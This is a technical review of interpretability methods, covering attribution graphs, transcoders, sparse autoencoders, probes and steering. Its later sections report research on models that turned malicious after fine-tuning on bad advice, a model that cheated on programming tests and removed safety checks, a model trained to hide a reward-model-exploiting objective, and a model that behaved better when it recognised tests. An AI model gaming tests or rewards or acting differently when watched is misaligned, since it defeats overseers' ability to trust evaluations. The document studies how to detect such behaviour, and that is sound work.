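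Since February 2026, it has been able to trace back from the difference between two logits, which suits questions such as why the model gave "sad" a higher logit than "happy". In January 2026, Decode Research fixed a bug that had exaggerated the error nodes in graphs made with skip transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3. Researchers should regenerate any such graphs made before version 0.3.1.

Neuronpedia offers the same method in a browser, with automated feature labels and no code to write. It started with Gemma 2 2B, later added Qwen3 4B, and has supported Gemma 3 since January 2026. For Gemma 2 2B, users can also steer features directly from the graph. It is the easiest place to try a short prompt before setting up the library.

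In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced a new kind of graph for Qwen3 1.7B (*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). It uses work by the research group OpenMOSS to replace both attention and the MLPs with sparse features. When a user selects an attention feature, the graph lists the pairs of features that led one token to attend to another. The standard graph leaves these pairs out.

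## Testing an attribution graph and finding what it leaves out

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The two models agree on the prompt because the error terms correct any difference between them, but they may respond differently to changes. To test the hypothesis, researchers measure how much of the graph consists of features and compare the two models' responses to changes.

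### How a transcoder can be right for the wrong reason

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders to imitate a network that replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. The network treats every number separately. In one version, 5% of the training data was a single repeated input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature for this input, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three.

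Suppose this feature's activation is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, and the feature writes that value to the first three outputs. On the repeated input, the activation is 1 and the output is correct. If the first number rises to 1.1, the network's first three outputs are 1.1, 1 and 1, but the transcoder's are all 1.1. An attribution graph for the repeated input would show three numbers combining into one feature, although the network never combines them.

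The Jacobian is the matrix describing how each output responds to a small change in each input. Penalising the difference between the two Jacobians removed the memorised feature, though Olah calls this work very preliminary. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoder features closely matching a single neuron agreed with the MLP's Jacobian much better than other features. This is a reason to be more careful with the other features, but it doesn't prove they are wrong. Olah expects superposition to blur a real model's Jacobian, so even a good transcoder shouldn't match it perfectly.

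### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph comes from features and how much from errors. Let $B_{t,v}$ be the influence of node $v$ on the output node $t$, and let $f_v$ be the share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, give the definitions as

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{u\,\in\,\text{tokens}} B_{t,u}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}.$$

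The sums for completeness cover the features and the output node, which has a weight of 1.

The small graph used to explain influence has a replacement score of 0.625. Feature 1 and the logit receive no input from errors, and feature 2 receives half its input from an error. Completeness is therefore (0.625 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 2.375 ≈ 0.84. This is higher than the replacement score because completeness gives partial credit to feature 2, while the replacement score counts only paths that avoid errors all the way from the prompt to the output.

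Ameisen and colleagues use graphs from their 18-layer model to illustrate how dictionaries differ. The scores below are for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The path lengths are for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:".

| Dictionary, 10 million features | Replacement | Completeness | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.61 | 0.80 | 2.3 |
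| Per-layer transcoders | 0.37 | 0.78 | 3.7 |

Completeness is nearly the same for both, but the replacement scores differ widely. Longer paths probably explain much of the difference. If 80% of the input at every step comes from features, a two-step path keeps 64% of its influence free of errors and a four-step path keeps only 41%.

More recent CLTs for Qwen3-8B have similar replacement scores. Zhuo and colleagues compared four training methods on the same 100 prompts. The best, which lets each token divide a fixed number of active features among the layers, scored 0.617 on replacement and 0.902 on completeness. A JumpReLU version came second on replacement, at 0.589, despite having the worst reconstruction. It had more paths through which influence could flow, because it had 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for the best method. Comparisons between dictionaries should therefore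 use the same L0, model and prompts.

A high replacement score doesn't make a graph faithful. The CLT that learned a lookup table for the two-step XOR network reconstructed every output perfectly, so its graphs would have no errors and a score of 1, but they would still miss the second step.

### Running the replacement model without corrections

A harder test removes the error terms and lets attention respond normally. Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts that the original 18-layer model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The largest CLT gave the same top token as the original model on about half of them.

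Passing this test does not guarantee a good graph. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned skip transcoders for GPT-2 to match the original model's predictions. The KL divergence, a measure of how far two sets of predictions differ, improved from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened from 0.723 to 0.705.

### Do changes have the predicted effects?

A CLT feature writes to several layers, which makes it awkward to intervene on. Adding its decoder direction at each layer could count its effect twice, because the model's later layers may already respond to the first addition. Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate the changed MLP outputs in advance, hold them fixed up to a chosen layer, and let the model compute the remaining layers.

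As in the "DAG" experiment, freezing attention nearly guarantees the direct effects, so the useful check is whether the output and features further along a path also change.

Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much each later feature changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence calculated from the graph was 0.72. Few pairs of features had a large predicted influence and no measured effect, or the reverse. But the comparison ignored signs, so it doesn't test whether the graphs correctly separate promotion from suppression. Some of the agreement probably comes from the nearly automatic direct effects.

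They also made matching changes in the local replacement model and the original, with attention frozen in both, and compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The match got worse in later layers, and the sizes of the effects became wrong much faster than their directions. This is probably because the original model rescales the residual stream when a change makes it larger, while the local replacement model keeps the old scale. Larger dictionaries did not fix the problem and were slightly worse on some measures. A graph is therefore a better guide to a feature's effect over the next few layers than to its effect much later in the model.

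Tests of individual circuits can also confirm the general account but not the details. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, separate paths handle the final digit and the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model were adding 9 to itself in the final column. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports a separate path for the final digit but doesn't establish exactly how it works.

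Most of these tests are also easier to pass because Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layer ranges for an intervention and reported the one with the largest effect.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known validated graph is for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues investigated whether Claude 3.5 Haiku identifies the state first or has just memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph had features for Dallas promoting features for Texas, and features for "capital" promoting features for saying a capital. Both paths led to features for saying "Austin". There was also evidence of a shortcut that skipped the state.

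The researchers fixed their labels and supernodes before testing them. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left Texas largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave completions that weren't capitals. The unchanged features matter because an intervention that merely damaged the model would probably have weakened both paths.

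"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the graph for a prompt that mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento". General damage to the model's computation is very unlikely to produce that particular answer, so this is strong evidence that later layers use the state to find the capital. Swapping in places that aren't US states sometimes needed a larger change, perhaps because they fit less naturally into a prompt about states.

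The swap doesn't show how often the model relies on the shortcut or how it stores the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. Lindsey and colleagues also chose this case from their successes.

### Missing attention circuits

A graph with frozen attention can't show why the model attended to one token and not another, which for some prompts is exactly what needs explaining. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". This is induction, in which a model continues a pattern from earlier in the text. The original graph from Ameisen and colleagues had an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but didn't show that the model attended to that token because it followed "Aunt".

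The same problem occurs with multiple-choice questions. When asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answered "B". The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the question but didn't show how the model selected B as the correct option.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. An attention head gives each pair of tokens a score before turning the scores into attention weights. If $x_q$ is the vector at the token that attends, $x_k$ is the vector at the token that might receive attention, and $W$ combines the head's query and key matrices, the basic score is $x_q^{\top} W x_k$. Replacing both vectors with their SAE descriptions gives

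$$x_q^{\top} W x_k = \sum_{i,j} z_i^{q}\, z_j^{k}\,(d_i^{\top} W d_j) + \text{terms involving biases and errors}.$$

Each term in the sum is one feature pair's contribution to the score, called a query–key attribution. If feature $i$ has an activation of 2 on the first token, feature $j$ has an activation of 3 on the second, and $d_i^{\top} W d_j$ is 0.5, the pair adds $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3$ to the score.

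The researcher also needs to know which heads carried each edge, but there are too many possible routes between distant layers. With 12 heads per layer, information crossing five layers can pass through any head or stay in the residual stream at each layer, which gives $13^5$, or about 371,000, routes even before counting the tokens along the way. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer of heads. The drawback is that connections through MLPs are no longer linear.

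In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads had already copied onto the "Sally" token the information that it followed "Aunt". Removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features from what the relevant heads read at "Sally" stopped the induction, and the model predicted generic aunt names instead. The intervention had to cover roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, possibly because other heads compensated when only a few were changed.

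For the question about the war, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing those features on option B and adding them to another option. But they couldn't fully trace how the model recognised the correct answer, because error nodes interrupted the path.

Sometimes the choice of head is the important step. When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model answered "Yes" through heads that attend when two properties match, but when asked whether it is red, it answered "No" through heads that attend when they don't. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to compute "yellow" first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

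Query–key attributions explain a token's attention score, but a token can also receive attention because other tokens have low scores. Researchers still have to look by hand for the inhibitory effects behind those low scores.

Another approach is to replace attention with sparse features. Multitoken transcoders, which Transformer Circuits Thread introduced, give each feature its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. Kamath and colleagues tried them but found that errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) developed Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention, and combined it with transcoders to recover an induction circuit in a two-layer model, which was too limited to show anything more interesting. The graphs that Lin and colleagues announced for Qwen3 1.7B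 use Lorsa features and include one for the Dallas prompt.

Researchers can also change the model to make its attention easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that it used fewer attention connections. Across ten graphs, explaining 90% of the attribution took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model, though the original may work differently from the retrained one. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, leave attention as it is and split each head's query–key space into a few interpretable parts.

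### Error nodes on unusual prompts

On some prompts, error nodes block nearly every path. Ameisen and colleagues give an extreme example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to write a macro that searches for passwords. The user had disguised the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The graph contained refusal features at the start of the reply, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell what triggered the refusal.

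This is unsurprising, since the CLT had probably seen little text like it. It is also unfortunate, because strange prompts are often the ones safety researchers most want to explain. Adding similar text to the dictionary's training data may help with a known type of prompt. Enlarging the dictionary is a general solution, but it takes a lot of compute. On Qwen3-8B, Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features.

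The errors also vary by layer. When every layer had the same number of active features, Zhuo and colleagues found that more than 40% of the variance was unexplained in layers 15 to 19, compared with less than 4% in the last of the 36 layers. Abstract features are most common in the middle of a model, so the largest errors may be where the most interesting steps happen.

### Features that stayed off

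Standard graphs include only active features, but a model sometimes gives an answer because a feature was suppressed. Ameisen and colleagues found this in how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers questions about people. The model has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are off, so they don't appear in the graph.

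Suppose one of these features receives an input of 3 from any question about a person and −5 from the features for Michael Jordan. On a question about Jordan, the total is −2, so the feature stays at zero. On a question about the invented Michael Batkin, the −5 is absent and the feature turns on at 3. Comparing the two prompts and including every feature active on either one reveals the suppression.

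The comparison works only if the researcher thinks of a suitable second prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching more generally by removing active features one at a time and recording which inactive ones turn on. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey and colleagues list how to find important suppressive edges as an open question.

### Chains that a CLT collapses

The shorter paths in CLT graphs can be an improvement because one missing feature is less likely to break them. For the Copenhagen prompt, the per-layer graph had a seven-step path made up only of Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1. But the CLT graph for this prompt also left out the Copenhagen and Denmark features that strengthened one another in the per-layer graph.

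*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a case where the choice of dictionary changes the whole explanation. Gemma 2 2B continues the MIT software licence's "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the per-layer graph, general features for lists of present-tense verbs combined with features for forms of "sell". Reversing the verb features made the model predict "selling", and doing so had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these features, and its graph ran mostly from the first two layers to the answer, which looks like pure memorisation. The true circuit is unknown, but the interventions favour the per-layer explanation.

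### Checks before asserting a circuit

1. Calculate both scores before and after pruning, then look for error nodes on the path that supports the conclusion. A good average can hide a large error at the one step that matters.
2. Check whether the graph merely traces the answer back to the same word in the prompt. If it does, find the heads that carried the edge and examine their query–key attributions.
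3. Make a graph for a contrasting prompt, and include features that are active on either one.
4. If the graph comes from a CLT, make another with per-layer transcoders. Where the second graph has an extra step, suppress that step's features in the original model and measure the output.
5. Write down the labels, the groups and the expected effects before intervening, including which features should stay the same. The usual controls for patching apply here too.
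6. Choose the strength and layer range on separate prompts, so that the reported result isn't just the best of many attempts. Give the most weight to changes in the output, and repeat the test with attention free to respond.
7. Where possible, swap an intermediate concept for another and predict the new answer in advance, as with Texas and California.
8. Test the circuit on related prompts. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers, so a claim about a general method needs evidence from many sums.

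## Finding unknown causes of behaviour compared with detecting known concepts

An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt, but developers often have broader questions. They may want to know why a model has started to behave badly, which means looking for a cause that nobody has named yet. They may also want to know whether a user's request is harmful, which means detecting a concept that people can already describe and label. Dictionaries have had their best-known successes in finding unnamed causes, and they have failed most clearly when used to detect labelled concepts.

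### Why bad car advice made GPT-4o malicious

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect at OpenAI by fine-tuning on bad advice in any of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

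The training data contained nothing about banks, so it doesn't explain by itself why the behaviour spread. Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in an SAE with 2.1 million features, which they had trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that tend to reveal misalignment, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.
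2. For each feature, compute $\Delta_i = \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{fine-tuned}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{original}}$, where the bar is an average over all tokens outside the system message.
3. Rank the features by $\Delta_i$, averaged over nine misaligned models, and keep the top 1,000.
4. Steer the original model with each of these at the same strength, and keep the 40 that make its answers most misaligned.
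5. For each of the 40, find the highest strength that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Keep the ten features with the largest effect.
6. Label the ten, and subtract their directions from the fine-tuned models to see whether the misalignment goes away.

The feature with the strongest effect ranked only tenth, so the ranking helps find candidates but does not measure their importance. In ordinary text, this feature fired most strongly on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chats, it fired on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine concerned sarcasm.

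Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Another experiment suggests why fine-tuning activates the feature. Adding the direction to the original model, with no other change, lowered its loss on every dataset of incorrect advice and raised it on almost all the datasets of correct advice. Training on bad advice can therefore reduce the loss by strengthening a character who gives bad advice, which also strengthens the character's other behaviours.

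This explanation is well supported but incomplete. Fine-tuning on different datasets produced different mixtures of bad behaviour, and steering with any one feature did not reproduce the mixture found in any fine-tuned model. For example, steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors.

### Using the feature as a warning sign

Across the advice and code datasets, the change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. The feature also gave early warning of misalignment when Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples. Its activation rose substantially with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

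The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. This model scored zero for misalignment on the 44 questions, but in other tests it was more likely to remove safety checks and to answer questions that required tools it didn't have.

A monitor that tracks only this feature can also fail to warn of misalignment. Fine-tuning on answers written by people made some models partly incoherent and raised their misalignment scores, but barely activated the feature. Wang and colleagues think a different process was responsible.

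It is also unclear whether the method would work if nobody knew about the misalignment, because the search had a large advantage in using the 44 questions that already elicited the behaviour. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking with 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead. The table shows six of the ten features.

| Feature | Rank on the 44 questions | Rank on fine-tuning data |
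|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Satire and sarcasm | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcastic fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Fictional conflict | 274 | Outside the top 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |

The four most important features were still in the top 100 out of 2.1 million, a short enough list to read. But the later steps select features by how much they increase misalignment, which requires a test for misalignment. Without one, an auditor would have to decide from the labels which of the hundred features matter, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether someone who didn't know the answer could do this. Ordinary post-training also changes a model much more than their fine-tuning did. They point out that it was brief and narrow, so the persona was probably one of the largest changes in the model.

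### The same search on open models

Other researchers partially replicated the result on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They subtracted the original model's average activation vector from the fine-tuned model's and found the 200 features, out of 131,072, whose decoder directions were most similar to the difference. These included features for evil characters, psychological manipulation and cruelty. Setting ten of them to zero at a single layer greatly reduced misaligned answers but didn't eliminate them, and the models stayed coherent. The top 200 features were fairly similar across fine-tuning runs with different random seeds.

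These features are harder to use as an alarm because they also grew stronger, though by less, in models trained on *good* medical advice. An increase may therefore mean only that someone has fine-tuned the model.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) addresses this by cancelling out the changes that come merely from training on a particular field. It then takes the 200 features with the largest remaining increase in each field and prioritises those that recur across fields. The final choice is manual and favours features whose labels mention topics such as jailbreaks, toxic content or manipulation. This is sensible, but the search still relies on an idea of what misalignment looks like.

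### A hidden objective in an auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find a problem without knowing what it was. They trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The model was first trained on invented documents about odd biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One such bias was giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit some of these biases. It also began to exploit others that it had seen only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

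Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. The successful teams used a mixture of SAEs, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective. An SAE can help because a feature active during a strange answer may also be active on the training documents that explain it, so an auditor can find those documents without first guessing the explanation.

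The game shows that an SAE can contribute to a successful audit, but not that the SAE was necessary. Each successful team also had the training data, and Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds documents by their meaning, was a good baseline. This model's training documents also explicitly described the preferences it was exploiting. A real model's training data may not describe its unwanted objective, which would make searching the data much less useful.

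Anthropic researchers used similar methods before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. According to the model's system card, they looked for features that had grown stronger during post-training, and found that some represented fake or suspicious content. Suppressing such representations made the model misbehave more often in some tests, which suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising that a situation was artificial. Good test results are less reassuring if the model can tell it is being tested. The finding was not a complete surprise, because the model had often said that it thought it was being tested.

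### Probes on 113 labelled datasets

When labelled examples of a concept already exist, a probe can be trained directly on the activation vectors instead of using a dictionary. SAE features might still help, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or the names of basketball players.

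For each dataset, they chose the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with five kinds of classifier trained on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" tests whether a practitioner would benefit from having SAE probes available. It doesn't rely only on counting how often the SAE probe wins, because with enough methods one will often win by luck. For each dataset, it selects the method with the best score on validation data and records that method's score on test data. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The practitioner would choose the SAE probe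 and end up with a worse classifier.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to be more useful in difficult conditions:

| Condition | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful improvement |
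| Noisy labels | Up to half the labels flipped | No improvement over logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Eight test sets unlike the training data | Often worse than logistic regression |

An SAE probe failed on one of the shifted datasets, where the task was to recognise the phrase "living room". A single feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after Kantamneni and colleagues translated the text into French. The feature fired on the English phrase but not on the French one, so a label such as "mentions of living rooms" was too broad.

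Results can also depend heavily on the baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues' SAE probes read only the last token of each text, and beat the ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's maximum over all the tokens raised this to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still read only one token. When the researchers added a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. An earlier report that SAE probes were slightly better used a weaker baseline and only one dataset.

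### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on a problem closer to its own work. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model, including requests disguised with a jailbreak. They tested the probes on new datasets, on jailbreaks not in the training data, and on requests that look harmful but aren't, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

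Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on new jailbreaks and datasets. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 SAE features fit the training data and worked on similar test data, but was clearly worse on the new jailbreaks and datasets. Training the SAE further on chats closed only about half the gap.

In 2025 the team announced that it would put less effort into fundamental SAE research, citing this result, failures by other groups and known faults such as absorption. It did not call SAEs useless, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 at the end of the year.

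Marks objected that this kind of experiment is a poor test of SAEs. Even with a perfect dictionary, a sparse probe might not generalise better than an ordinary probe, because the idea that classifiers should rely on a few concepts could be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues make a similar point about their own work. This is a good reason not to treat the results as settling whether SAE features are real.

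However, the objection doesn't cover all the evidence. Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions, without restricting it to a few features, and it too did significantly worse on the new data than a probe on the original activations. The SAE had therefore lost information relevant to harmful intent. They could not tell whether the SAE had failed to learn a concept the model has, or whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the ordinary probe combines many other concepts.

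### Steering towards a chosen concept

The best-known negative result on steering comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which covers 500 concepts. According to the summary in *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), a language model judged whether each steered answer was fluent, relevant and about the chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than steering with an SAE feature, as did fine-tuning. SAEs were also worse at detecting the concepts than four other methods, including logistic regression and prompting.

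Some of the original gap in the steering comparison comes from how Wu and colleagues selected features. They chose the feature that best predicted the concept's presence in text, but a feature that detects a concept well may not be good at producing it. Later work chose features by their effect on the output, which improved SAE steering considerably.

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares methods for making a model answer in a chosen language. It uses 70 questions in each of 32 languages and scores each method by the harmonic mean of two percentages, one for how often the answers are in the target language and one for how relevant they are to the questions. The table shows averages over the 32 languages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

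| Method | Combined score | In the target language | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means in the residual stream | 84.5 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Language-specific neurons | 80.1 | 80.2 | 80.0 |
| Instruction in English | 67.7 | 54.8 | 88.5 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 48.6 | 34.0 | 85.2 |
| Difference of means in SAE features | 42.3 | 29.5 | 74.3 |

The top method subtracts the average activation vector for the source language from the average for the target language and adds the result to the residual stream. The SAE version does the same with feature activations and then decodes the change. It scored half as high, mainly because the model usually failed to switch language.

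Steering with the SAE had half the effect of the direct method, but the two methods differed in more than the use of an SAE. SAEs were available for only five layers, and the selected settings used layer 25 for the SAE and layer 20 for the direct method. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that one complete procedure outperformed another, which does not establish that the SAE features themselves caused the gap.

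The steering strengths are also hard to compare. The paper lists a strength of 5 for both methods, although according to its text SAE steering worked best at 15. Even equal strengths can produce changes of different sizes. At strength $\alpha$, the direct method always adds a vector of length $\alpha$, while the SAE method makes a change of length $\alpha$ in the space of features, before decoding. If two features change equally and their decoder directions have length 1, the decoded change has length $1.22\alpha$ when the directions are 60° apart and $0.71\alpha$ when they are 120° apart.

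CLaS-Bench suggests reconstruction error as one possible cause of the gap. The method adds the error back, but the steering vector still lacks any information about language that the dictionary missed, which could weaken its effect. The SAE's training text may also have covered some of the languages poorly.

The comparison does not clearly favour supervised methods either. One of them, the direction from a linear probe, did almost as badly as the SAE. On a second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, the English instruction scored higher than the difference of means (90.2 against 83.1), the reverse of their order on the first model. There were no SAEs to test on Aya-Expanse-8B. CLaS-Bench also cites work by Chou and colleagues in which changing a single SAE feature switched the language up to 90% of the time. That figure comes from a different experiment, but it makes a general failure of SAE features less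 likely.

### Does the distinction explain the results?

Peng and colleagues propose that these results conflict less than they seem to, because probing and steering start with a concept the researcher supplies, while an investigation has to find the concept. They argue that SAEs are especially good at discovery because an SAE produces a list of candidate concepts long enough to contain unexpected ones and short enough to search. Other methods are usually better once the researcher knows what to look for.

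There is reason to expect this pattern. An SAE is trained without labels and loses some of the information in the activations, while a probe is trained directly on the labels and can use all of that information. Errors also matter less in discovery. A feature that misses half the cases of a concept is a poor detector, but it can still lead a researcher to the concept, which they can then test by other means.

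The evidence about known concepts is strong for detection, where several groups got similar results on many datasets. It is weaker for steering, where results depend heavily on choosing the right feature. The distinction between unknown causes and known concepts also leaves out cases where researchers know the concept but have no labels that isolate it. For example, removing features related to gender improved a classifier that had confused profession with gender, although the two could not be separated using its training data. Marks thinks interpretability could be most valuable for problems like this, but also notes that deleting gendered words worked well on this task, so it was easier than it first seemed.

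The best controlled evidence Peng and colleagues cite for discovery comes from analysing text. Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on vectors representing whole texts, selected the features that predicted an outcome, such as how many people engaged with a headline, and turned their labels into hypotheses. These hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from topic models, word counts or a prompted language model, and people rated them as more helpful. This supports the general argument, but it concerns patterns in a dataset, not the causes of a model's behaviour.

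Where researchers have compared SAEs with simpler tools for finding problems, the SAE's advantage has often disappeared. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a feature for ungrammatical text disagreed with many labels in a well-known grammar dataset. They had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the vote differed from 25% of the labels. Using another feature, they found that in a dataset for telling AI-written text from human text, the AI's texts ended with a full stop more often. Logistic regression could have led to either discovery. It flagged many of the same wrong labels in the grammar dataset and responded most strongly to punctuation in the other. Smith and colleagues used SAEs to find formatting differences in their harmful-request data, but thought they could probably have found them without SAEs given more time.

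The persona study has a similar gap, because Wang and colleagues say that SAEs helped them make progress faster than simpler methods did but give no measurements. They also describe work by Soligo and colleagues, who took the difference between the average activations on aligned and misaligned answers. Adding the resulting direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made several misaligned models more aligned. Finding a direction that controls emergent misalignment therefore doesn't require an SAE. The SAE's contribution was to split the change into parts with readable labels, such as a toxic character and several kinds of sarcasm. Nobody in either study measured how much those labels improved an investigator's guesses.

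A better test would give many auditors the same models, training data and time, and give a random half of them a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The other half should have good alternatives, including semantic search and a language model that reads answers from before and after fine-tuning. Some of the models should have nothing wrong with them, because an auditor who expects a problem can build a convincing story from alarming feature labels. These models are especially important in comparisons before and after training, because features with alarming labels also grew in the models trained on good medical advice.

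The test should also use several SAEs. Wang and colleagues used only one. Many features change with the random seed, so an auditor with a different SAE might have found a clearer version of the toxic persona feature or missed it. Finally, the comparison should include the compute used to train the SAE, which may be hard to justify for one investigation but worthwhile if many share the SAE.

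## Raw neurons and other alternatives to a trained dictionary

A dictionary takes time to train, fails to reconstruct part of every activation vector, and depends partly on the random seed. A model's own MLP neurons need no extra training, and their contributions add up exactly to the MLP's output. Researchers moved away from neurons mainly because they were hard to label. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoder features with neurons whose activations exceeded a threshold. The features were clearly more interpretable and produced better attribution graphs. Several projects have since reconsidered using neurons. Two newer methods, the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders, use neither neurons nor a dictionary.

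### Small circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argued that neurons had done badly in earlier circuit experiments partly because researchers had used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of its neurons' activations. An MLP computes the activations $h$, then multiplies them by a matrix to get its output, $W_{\text{down}}h$. A single active neuron typically changes every coordinate of the output (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B), so even a one-neuron computation looks spread out. Using $h$ instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

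SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons until Arora and colleagues also changed the attribution method. They replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which scores a neuron $v$ as

$$\Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

where $\Delta v$ is the difference in its activation between two contrasting prompts and $m$ is the output measure. RelP calculates the gradient through a simplified copy of the model. Like the local replacement model, this copy freezes attention patterns and normalisation. It also treats each neuron's nonlinearity as multiplication by a fixed number, and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two values together.

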